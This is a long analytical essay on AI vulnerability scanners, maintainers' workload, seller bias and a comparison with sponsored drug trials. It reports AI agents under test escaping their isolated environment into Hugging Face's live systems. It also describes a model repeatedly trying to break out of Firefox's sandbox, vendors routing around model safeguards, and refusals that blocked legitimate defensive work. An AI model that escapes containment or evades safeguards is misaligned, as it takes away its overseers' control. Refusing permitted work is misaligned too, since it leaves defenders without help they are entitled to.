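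Scans by Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than these tools. But he acknowledges that Mythos scanned curl last, after the easier bugs had been fixed. A fair comparison would run every tool on the same earlier version of curl. Stenberg is much surer that AI tools in general beat older code analysers, so his account is stronger evidence that AI helps defenders than that Mythos is unusually good.

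In late October, curl joined OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects. On 5 November its maintainers received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives their verdicts:

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with advice that would have created the flaw it warned of | 1 |

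The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of 45 reports (91%) but a vulnerability in only 5 (11%), so its success rate depends heavily on which is counted. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks the scanner labels bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of its reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Some of that gap arises because curl has been raising its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic had not presented the findings as alarming, since the scanner rated 44 of the 45 as low severity.

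Stenberg and some colleagues sell support for curl, so they benefit if it looks secure, and overworked maintainers have a reason to downgrade reports. However, the OSS-Scanner reports and curl's assessments are public, so anyone who thinks a verdict is too lenient can dispute it.

The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects, had a better first impression of Mythos. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* calls scans of two projects "specific, well-reasoned, and detailed enough to provide value", and discloses that a donation from Anthropic made the scanning possible. The praise is plausible, but curl's counts are better evidence because they show how many reports failed.

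### What it took to fix Firefox

Firefox is the strongest case for a large benefit. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Its engineers mention "long days over the last few months". More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases.

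The jump from 22 security bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6 to 271 found with Mythos Preview reflects both the new model and a new system Mozilla built for running it. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the earlier scan covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, including the 22 security bugs, 14 of which were high severity. After fixing the first bugs Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla built its own system to run models on many files at once, remove duplicates and track repairs. Mozilla was already finding many more bugs with Opus 4.6 before it switched to Mythos Preview, and it says that better models improve every stage of the system.

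The count of 271 includes only bugs Mozilla fixed, so it leaves out any false reports its staff had to reject. Mozilla rates a bug "high" based on symptoms such as a memory error, without building an exploit, and an attacker would usually need to chain several such bugs together to take over the browser. The 180 bugs rated high therefore shouldn't be counted as 180 separate ways to break into a computer. The rating policy is still sensible for deciding what to fix, because proving that each bug was exploitable would take time away from repairs.

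Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, which may influence its account. It published a sample of bug reports that it would normally have kept private for months, so that outsiders could judge the findings. Mozilla also found evidence in its logs that an earlier redesign of the browser had worked, a benefit that a count of bugs leaves out. The model had tried many times to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that the redesign had closed.

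Firefox probably yielded so many more bugs than curl partly because it is far larger and more complicated. The method may also have mattered. Mozilla's system had the model write and run tests that triggered each suspected bug, while the curl scan in May checked its findings by rereading the source code. Mozilla also had engineers who could adjust the system as results came in. A project with one part-time maintainer could benefit much less from the same model.

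### Correct reports in unmanageable numbers

In 2025 maintainers complained mostly about "slop", AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg says slop has practically vanished from curl's inbox since the spring of 2026. The reports are now mostly accurate, but there are too many of them.

The same thing happened to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), says reports to the kernel team's private security list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by early 2026. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Different people also began to report the same bug, which had never happened before and now happened daily.

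Duplicate bug reports waste maintainers' time. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list …* describes maintainers pointing reporters to fixes merged weeks earlier. But duplicates also support the AI developers' argument that defenders need to hurry, because if two well-meaning researchers with AI tools find the same flaw independently, a criminal with similar tools could too. Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, drew the related conclusion that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" and don't belong on a private list.

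Many correct reports are also not about security. According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), most of the bugs its security team receives were sent there because the reporter misunderstood which attacks the kernel is meant to resist. Curl's maintainers found the same error in OSS-Scanner's reports, though people make it as well.

The volume affects people who never see the original reports. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which many organisations use to decide what to patch. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that the kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days in July. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, said that reviewing each one was becoming impractical. He suggested updating every machine weekly instead, but acknowledged that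 large organisations with long testing procedures would struggle to. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that by September Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, had moved to updates every two weeks.

Most of the kernel's catalogued flaws are low priority or affect obsolete drivers, according to TechSpot (2026). Maintainers responded to some of them by deleting the old code, which removed dozens of flaws at once and left less code to maintain. This helps defenders, but a count of patches would barely reflect it.

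curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. In May, its total for all the years up to then had been 188. Stenberg notes that many of the new ones depend on strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. The number of fixed vulnerabilities can therefore rise very fast while users become only slightly safer.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that volunteers can help assess and repair them. It still handles serious flaws in private. Stenberg says the number of reports was the only reason for the change, and that all the key maintainers feel overloaded. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the publicly reported flaws before users receive a fix.

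Pressure on the kernel may be easing. In November Torvalds suggested that the worst might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). In BPF, one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes had begun to outnumber bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. If that spreads, the overload of 2026 will look like the work of clearing a backlog. Stenberg, however, expects no relief at curl for several months.

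### Patch the Planet and the free scanner

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how they handle the work that follows a discovery. *Patch the Planet* (2026) gives OpenAI's aim as reducing the burden on maintainers. In that program, Trail of Bits engineers check the model's findings, spend a week on each project, and help write the patches. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner sends its findings straight to maintainers.

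Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the company's staff proposed 64 changes to 19 projects, which accepted 37 of them. The staff also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which soon had a fix. Some of the changes were new tests or features that maintainers had wanted for a while, so the 37 accepted changes aren't all vulnerability fixes. Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions may not have been security fixes.

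The firm's running totals in *From the maintainers* covered 72 codebases by early November:

| State of the issue | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |
| Total reported | 2,055 | 100% |

By 22 May, maintainers had fixed a much smaller share of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them, 6%. The two shares are only loosely comparable, because Trail of Bits had had more than four months and some of its issues may not be vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reports that maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of Anthropic's 1,596 reports, so they weren't ignoring the company.

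Two-thirds of the Patch the Planet issues still had no patch, even though professional engineers were there to write them. Trail of Bits agrees with OpenAI that finding flaws is now the easy part. NCC Group's *Moving beyond Mythos* estimates that fixing flaws probably costs several times more than finding them. Trail of Bits and NCC Group both sell help with fixing flaws, so they have a reason to stress its cost, but the number of unpatched issues supports their view.

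Good reports can speed up the work considerably. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, fixed all eight issues within hours of Trail of Bits reporting them. Trail of Bits also says that GPT-5.5-Cyber took under a day to set up a testing system that would have taken one of the firm's experts two to three weeks. The figure for the expert is an estimate, since nobody timed one doing the same job, and participants in Microsoft's trials greatly overestimated how much time they saved.

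In the largest single search, OpenAI disclosed 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in November. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian report on the results, OpenAI built working exploits for 948 of them. Each lets an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. A working exploit is much stronger proof that a flaw is real than a model's confidence. Analysing the code and building the exploits cost $1.21 million, or about $1,280 per exploit, not including the kernel maintainers' time. Only 21 of the exploits worked in the hardened setup that Google uses for a hacking competition, where human and other entrants demonstrated 26 in all of 2026.

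Maintainers who took part in Patch the Planet praise it warmly in comments on the Trail of Bits website. One project had passed a security audit the year before, and the team still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. The comments are anonymous, and Trail of Bits chose them. The firm's chief executive has also promoted the scheme in Risky Bulletin's *Sponsored* (2026), the kind of interview that companies pay for. Participants receive six months of ChatGPT Pro from OpenAI. The comments are most useful where they explain why the scheme helped. One maintainer writes that other AI-generated reports are usually right that a bug exists but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project", which matches curl's experience with OSS-Scanner.

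An engineer from Trail of Bits can correct that mistake before the maintainer sees the report, but maintainers who use OSS-Scanner have to correct it themselves. Stenberg filed curl's 45 reports using scripts and a good deal of manual work, and spread them over several days to spare the team. He found the reports far too long. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the report and write the fix. When he wrote, 11 of the 41 real problems were still waiting, and curl had not yet examined another 23 findings that the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs. He may withdraw curl from the service if the findings stay this trivial.

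Stenberg also gives the best argument for the service, that someone else would probably have found and reported the same flaws anyway. A scanner that needs no engineer can also reach far more projects than a scheme that spends a week of an expert's time on each. Anthropic does use human reviewers in its main disclosure process, and its public dashboard for that process lets readers filter flaws by the severity that the model, the outside reviewers or the maintainers assigned. Automated scanning might therefore suit a project with curl's experience but overwhelm a smaller one.

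Projects can reduce the number of bad reports they receive by giving models security guidance. Trail of Bits found that models rate almost everything as critical unless they are given the project's definition of severity. One cryptography project's written guidance greatly reduced false positives, especially when a file in the code pointed models to it. The three false positives in curl's Mythos scan concerned behaviour that curl had documented, so written guidance helps only if the model takes it into account.

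### Security teams and models that refuse

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies testing the new models on their own work also consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked the findings. XBOW, a startup that sells AI-driven security testing, found Mythos "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less good at confirming that an exploit worked. XBOW's own tools do that confirming, so it gains from the finding, although it also praised Mythos.

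Testers complain most about refusals. Confirming a flaw usually requires triggering it, so a model that describes a flaw but refuses to trigger it leaves the tester with an unconfirmed report, which maintainers don't want. Mozilla's early experiments, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical. Its later system worked because the models could run tests and discard whatever they couldn't reproduce. The kernel team now requires a tested demonstration with every report of a flaw found by AI.

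Developers have a good reason for such refusals, because a working demonstration is also what an attacker needs. But the refusals can hinder defenders during an attack. LRQA, a company that sells security services, reports that Hugging Face tried to use public models while responding to a break-in, and that they refused its security questions. Hugging Face complained that its attacker had no usage policy to obey. Hugging Face hosts AI models for anyone to download, so it benefits when customers prefer those to the closed models that refused.

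*The safety penalty*, from the networking company Cisco's threat research group, Talos, makes the same complaint about everyday work, such as asking a model to decode deliberately scrambled malware. Cisco is a partner of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has some reason to play such problems down. Security vendors have started to switch between several models or run open ones on their own machines, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). They are paying for extra systems to get around safeguards in products that AI developers advertise to defenders.

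Cisco Talos advises organisations to record how often models refuse their requests. A security team knows which of its requests were legitimate, so its log could show how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. The developers' own figures don't show this. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for Astra covers attempts to trick the model, and Anthropic's 60% fall in blocks with Fable 5.2 doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks stopped legitimate work.

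## How security specialists and policy analysts judged the claims

Maintainers can tell whether a bug report is right by reading their own code. But most of the security specialists and policy analysts who judged Mythos Preview in April 2026 couldn't use the model and had to rely largely on what Anthropic had published. Their verdicts are only as reliable as the reasons they gave, and events since April have tested several of those reasons.

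### A publicity campaign about a real danger

Six days after the launch, the security researcher Bruce Schneier called it "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He wrote that it had worked, because many reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points uncritically. He guessed that OpenAI had announced a restricted model of its own partly to win back attention. But he accepted that the new models write exploits without human help and can chain several bugs into one attack. He wrote that people who were panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the exact timing.

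These judgements are compatible because one is about how Anthropic presented the model and the other about what the model can do. A lock maker who publicises a real wave of burglaries is telling the truth, but he is also advertising. The advertising would show in what he left out, such as how many of the burgled houses had his locks.

Schneier also thought defenders had an advantage for the moment, because AI can find a flaw more easily than it can both find one and build an exploit, and a defender only needs to find it. But this leaves out repairing the flaw, which has been much slower than finding it. Schneier's forecast that the advantage would shrink has held up better. In September, Mythos 5.1 was no better than its predecessors at finding flaws, but it took control of more targets.

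### What Schneier and Lie wanted to see

Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie made a more careful case in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay that first ran in The Globe and Mail. They credit Anthropic with doing much of what security researchers have long asked for by holding the model back while large vendors patched their software. But they object that the public saw only "a highlight reel". Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for its previous flagship model, but it did not report how often Mythos Preview had flagged sound code as vulnerable.

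Schneier and Lie argue that nobody can tell whether the published examples are typical without the false-positive rate of the model's unfiltered output. The 89% agreement on severity doesn't provide that rate. The rate matters because a model that raises thousands of false alarms needs scarce experts to sort them, while one that is nearly always right could replace those experts.

Anthropic's figures from May and curl's verdicts on the free scanner's reports have since partly answered this question. Both are encouraging, but Anthropic is the seller, curl is only one project, and neither set of results shows how many candidate findings the automatic checks had already rejected.

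Schneier and Lie also doubted that the benefit would reach all the software that needs it. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, which includes popular open-source programs, browsers and the Linux kernel. The software in industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks resembles that data less, so Mythos working alone would probably find fewer flaws there. But an attacker who knew the field could guide the model through systems that Anthropic's engineers lack the knowledge to check. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted structured access for academics and specialists, such as those who work on medical device security.

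Readers of Schneier's blog raised some fair objections. One wrote that such software is usually so insecure that nobody needs Mythos to break it. Another worried that professors would share the model with their graduate students. Anthropic moved closer to the proposal when it admitted hospitals and utilities to Glasswing. But a hospital that uses a medical device may not be able to reverse-engineer the device's software, so there is still a case for including specialists.

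Schneier and Lie's political objection is that one company was deciding whose systems to defend first. Anthropic has limited staff and will miss things, and if it misses a flaw in a hospital's software, the people harmed will have had no say in the decision. Schneier and Lie don't accuse Anthropic of bad faith. They expect regulation eventually, and until then they want internationally coordinated independent audits, compulsory publication of aggregate results, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Compulsory publication would address the conflict of interest fairly directly, because Anthropic could no longer choose which numbers to release.

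One commenter under the essay dismissed the claims altogether because no flood of patches for critical flaws had appeared. He was only partly wrong. A flood of patches did come, including nearly 1,450 from Oracle in July, according to Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI*, but most of the flaws catalogued in the Linux kernel, at least, are minor.

### Reasons for believing Anthropic

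In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the journalist Casey Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which he gave as one reason for seeking other people's opinions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, told him that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". Stamos expected freely downloadable models to catch up at finding bugs within about six months, after which ransomware gangs could use them cheaply and without leaving traces for the police. He is now chief product officer at Corridor, a firm in the security market, which gains from alarm. The article also quotes the security chief of Cisco, a Glasswing partner.

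Stamos acknowledged that he didn't know whether defenders could ever finish finding and fixing flaws. He said the pool of flaws is huge but finite if Mythos is only a step beyond human ability, but the work never ends if every new model reveals kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. Anthropic's promise of a durable advantage for defenders is much easier to believe if the pool is finite. Evidence from the Linux kernel is mixed, because the pressure on its maintainers seemed to be easing in November, but OpenAI disclosed its huge batch of new flaws that same month.

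The research firm Forrester, which sells advice on security, also treated the claims as valid. Its analysts argued that 12 companies, many of them competitors, would not have worked together if the old methods could deal with the problem. But the partners received free credits and a head start on their rivals, which would be reason enough to join even if the danger were modest.

Forrester's forecasts about the market are more useful. In a traditional penetration test, hired experts try to break into a customer's systems. Firms charge roughly $20,000 to $120,000 for one, partly because few people are skilled at finding flaws. Forrester expects AI to end that scarcity and spending to shift to repairs. It also calls Anthropic the most important partner for every security company. If that is right, many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic in public now have a commercial reason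 to stay on good terms with it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had better support for its view that policymakers should treat Mythos as a national security risk. Its paper, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, cites independent evaluations as well as Anthropic's own tests. Those evaluations mostly concern attacks, so they support the warning better than they support a claim of benefit to defenders.

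People who believed Anthropic about the model still disagreed over who would gain from it. Many governments keep secret stocks of zero-days to use against adversaries. Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that governments should now report these flaws for repair, because adversaries with AI will find them too. Forrester expects governments to use their stocks quickly, before they lose their value. Both assume the model has the same ability, but defenders gain if the flaws are reported and lose if they are used. Techdirt also asks who will protect dentists' offices, hospitals and town councils, which often run old systems and have little money to replace them.

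### The case that it was hype

The writer Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that Mythos Preview continued a trend several years old. In 2024 researchers had found that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known flaws they gave it, and Anthropic had credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on one well-known benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and Newport regarded this gain as solid incremental progress.

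The size of the improvement depends on the measure. On that benchmark, the share of failures fell from 33.4% to 16.9%. In the Firefox test, the number of usable attacks rose from 2 to 181. Newport cites the researcher Philo Groves, who noted that testers had to disable some common protections for the Firefox test, but the comparison between the models is still useful if both faced the same conditions. Finding thousands of zero-days instead of hundreds is a sizeable gain, but the Firefox result shows a far larger gain in exploiting flaws. Newport's argument is therefore stronger against Anthropic's claim that defenders benefit than against its claim that the model is dangerous.

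The three outside confirmations Newport cites all come from one experiment, run by Aisle, a competitor of Anthropic. He cites Hugging Face's chief executive, Aisle's Stanislav Fort and Schneier as if they had separately confirmed that cheaper models could find the same flaws. A reader pointed out that the Hugging Face executive was only quoting Aisle's re-test, and Schneier's post relies on it too.

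Newport concludes that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone can verify them independently. That rule was defensible in the first days after the launch, but it also requires people to stop discounting a claim once it has been verified. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mozilla's engineers have since verified a good deal of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview, though much less about its net effect on defenders.

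Some critics go further and argue that the warnings of danger are themselves advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) observes that developers publish system cards voluntarily, although the cards look like compulsory safety disclosures. It cites a widely repeated story in GPT-4's card that omits the prompts and interventions of the people involved. This shows how an omission can make a model look more independent than it was, though the story isn't about hacking. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that talk of danger helps fend off regulators.

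If Anthropic was trying to avoid regulation, it failed badly. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how the Trump administration had firmly favoured light regulation but issued an order on 2 June about screening some models before release. On 12 June, the administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and Fable. Officials acted after Amazon, a Glasswing partner that sells Anthropic's models, told them about a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic may not have foreseen any of this in April, so these events don't prove that its warnings were sincere, but they show that alarming the public can cost a company sales.

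### Who gains from a restricted release

Few policy analysts wrote directly about the commercial interest. One who did was Madhavi Singh, in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, where she declared no conflicts of interest. Singh argues that Glasswing could break the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Google could use Mythos Preview to secure its browser, and CrowdStrike could also use the model, while competing browser makers and smaller security firms could not. When such a model became generally available, the excluded companies' products might be less secure than members' products.

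The argument shows that the phrase "helps defenders" is ambiguous. A security firm outside Glasswing also defends people, and it may lose customers because a member got the model first. Singh notes that AI companies have "cried wolf" before. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as possibly too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared didn't follow the model's release. She proposes that Anthropic ask the US Department of Justice to review the arrangement, including whether the security reasons justify limiting access. The department quickly reviewed cooperation between medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a review need not take long enough to defeat the arrangement's purpose.

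Some of Singh's worry has faded since Anthropic enlarged the programme and let partners share findings outside it, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports. A head start of a few months can still be valuable in such a fast-moving market.

Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, object that Anthropic turned to companies that profit from AI development and invited no unions, civil-society groups or independent researchers. They concede that one could see Mythos as a security problem for specialists to solve. A union probably couldn't have patched OpenBSD, but it might have asked who would pay for the extra work. Scorah and Petras run an alliance of organisations that hold AI companies to account, so they have an interest in including such groups.

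Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls Anthropic's decision reasonable but objects that the public had to rely on the company's goodwill. It argues that regulators should be able to test a model and pause its release. The Stimson Center has nearly the opposite concern, that tighter control will concentrate power in a few companies and agencies. It would put the effort into patching and stronger systems, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Neither accuses Anthropic of inventing the danger. Just Security also mentions reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos within weeks of the launch, which weaken any claim that a restricted release limits a model to defenders.

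Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is blunter about motives. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic has marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". She was talking about changes to the company's general safety policy, not about what Mythos does for defenders.

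*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) blog post by a former intern there, says little about developers' commercial interest but helps in judging how much their products could benefit defenders. It reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that weak control of identities, such as stolen passwords, played a part in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations. A tool that finds flaws in code does little about stolen passwords, so if these figures are representative, even an excellent scanner would address only part of what defenders face. Several of the post's figures on the threat come from CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products and belong to Glasswing, so even independent commentary can rely on sellers' estimates.

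The post also called fears of autonomous AI attacks "misplaced" for the time being, but OpenAI's models had carried out such an attack by the end of July.

### The espionage report of November 2025

Specialists had already argued about Anthropic's evidence five months before Mythos. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) said that in mid-September the company had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its models to spy on other organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said the AI had worked without much human intervention. Anthropic's own threat intelligence team investigated the campaign.

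The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained to CyberScoop that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as an intruder's internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own records. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that methods for detecting them already existed. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some researchers called it "made up", while others accused Anthropic of overstating what had happened.

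Without indicators such as a list of addresses, a bank could not check whether the same group had targeted it, and a rival security firm could not test Anthropic's account against its own data. Readers had to take Anthropic's word for the attack, the Chinese connection and how much of the work the AI did. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving such details out, such as protecting the victims or a continuing investigation. If the attackers used common tools, as Beaumont said, there may also have been few distinctive traces to publish. But Anthropic could have shared the records privately with an outside investigator and let them publish a conclusion.

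Other specialists told CyberScoop that the report confirmed fears they already had. That is weak support, because a report can match expectations and still be wrong in its details. CSIS later wrote that an AI agent "reportedly" did most of the work in the campaign, and in the next sentence called it one of the first "confirmed" cases. The criticism doesn't show that the campaign was invented, and the attacks that models carried out in 2026 make Anthropic's account more plausible, though they can't show what a particular group did in September 2025.

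### Brockman's warning and the open letter

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and got into Hugging Face's live systems. Public models refused to answer Hugging Face's own security questions, probably during this break-in. The next month, Greg Brockman told organisations in *The Defender's Window* that they had a short time to strengthen their defences. He explained that the agents had combined previously unknown flaws with passwords leaked online.

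Brockman, OpenAI's president, admits that the company underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability. This counts against OpenAI's judgement of cyber risk, and the error was in the direction one would expect from a company with models to release. But the admission isn't purely against OpenAI's interest, because customers also learn from it that the models are stronger than the company had thought.

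He argued that criminals would soon have capable hacking models whatever OpenAI did, because other companies were releasing downloadable models with hacking skills only a few months behind the best. Defenders, he said, could use the same skills first to clear out old flaws. In the longer run, he expected models to write much safer code and to prove mathematically that programs are secure, which could remove whole classes of flaws before attackers saw the code. This is a better argument for a lasting advantage than faster bug-hunting, which attackers can do too. However, a proof covers only the properties that someone has specified, and proving a program correct wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from using the leaked passwords that helped them get into Hugging Face.

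Brockman offers his personal website as evidence. A public OpenAI model found 13 problems with it in about 15 minutes, including settings that let others forge emails from him, and then fixed them in about an hour. The example includes the repair, which most developers' statistics leave out. But it covers only one small site, many of the problems probably weren't exploitable on their own, and Brockman is OpenAI's president.

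He also reports that AI now sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them. He doesn't say how many real attacks the AI dismisses. The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often failed to catch that kind of mistake.

Two of Brockman's ten recommendations name OpenAI products, and at least seven involve using an AI agent. He says that competitors' tools are worth considering and that getting capable AI to defenders matters more than the brand. Gizmodo found it unsurprising that his advice included buying more AI, but conceded that he might be right. It also suggested that he wanted agents to write patches without waiting for human review. That is a little unfair, since he recommends keeping human review for consequential changes.

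Lior Div, the chief executive of 7AI, which sells AI agents for security teams, responded more warmly. 7AI's *OpenAI Put a Timer on the Defender's Window* presents the July attack as a reason to trust the warning, because OpenAI had watched its own agents do the damage. Div also says the debate over whether AI is ready for security operations is over, partly because OpenAI uses it to sort alerts. That doesn't follow, since a company can adopt a tool before knowing how often it fails. He makes a better point, though one less convenient for a seller, when he suggests that defenders may take longer than attackers to benefit from the same model. Attackers can let an agent try anything and keep what works, while defenders must be able to trust each conclusion. Div says his customers' analysts re-ran the agents' investigations for weeks before giving the agents more work.

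On 27 August more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter with much the same message, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that AI attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. It does not mention the attack on Hugging Face. The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best-known signatories would all gain if organisations followed the advice.

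Some of that advice doesn't favour the most expensive products. The signatories recommend cheaper models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones only for the hardest problems. Much of the rest is ordinary good practice, such as limiting who can access what. They also ask governments to speed up trusted access programmes and to pay for the defence of essential services that can't afford it. Hospitals and water utilities do need the help, but part of the public money would probably go to the companies that signed.

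The letter's signatories also propose a sensible way to measure progress, by how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether the fixes work. They list this among the duties of security companies and their technology partners. The duties they give the AI developers include providing access, funding, training and shared tools, but not measuring whether any of it protects anyone.

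## What other industries show about sellers who assess their own products

Outsiders have tested so few of AI developers' claims about helping defenders that no one can measure how far commercial interest distorts them. Medicine has much better data. Manufacturers pay for many of the trials of their own drugs and other bodies pay for the rest, so researchers can compare the two sets of trials.

### Drug trials with and without a sponsor

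Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) brings together 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would. A sponsor's favourable conclusion is therefore still evidence, but weaker than the same conclusion from someone else.

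Lundh and colleagues found little sign that sponsors run worse trials, which would be the usual explanation. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on points that medical reviewers check to judge a trial's quality, such as whether the researchers assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments and kept track of everyone who took part. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

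A company can pass all these checks and still choose a question that suits it, for instance by testing its drug against a weak rival. It can also write up the results generously. Conclusions matched the results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies presumably pay for large trials mainly when a drug already looks promising. Nobody assigns sponsors to drugs at random, so the review can't separate that explanation from bias.

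Anthropic followed the first practice when it compared Mythos Preview with its own older models, and Microsoft followed the second in its sales brochure for Security Copilot. Checking the quality of Microsoft's trials would not have revealed the problem with the brochure.

Not every study finds the sponsor effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a study of abdominal surgery, counts 11 earlier studies of surgical research, of which five found the effect and six did not. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the kind of research. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combines medical reviews published from 1998 to 2023 and finds a much smaller effect in randomised trials than in observational studies, in which researchers compare people who chose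 a treatment with people who didn't. In observational studies, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher with an industry sponsor.

Odds differ from probabilities. If half of independent observational studies found a significant result, the odds would be 1 to 1. Odds of 22.4 to 1 mean a probability of about 96%, so a sponsored study would be nearly twice as likely to find one. That is a very large effect, and it matters because most of the evidence that AI helps defenders comes from observational studies or simple counts. If security research resembles medicine, Microsoft's randomised trials deserve much more trust than its comparisons between customers who did and didn't adopt Copilot.

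The effect of industry funding may be weaker when companies pay for only part of a trial. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results that favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded entirely by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol, the detailed plan of a trial, made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a gap that chance could easily produce. The most cited trials are not typical, though, and favourable results probably attract more citations.

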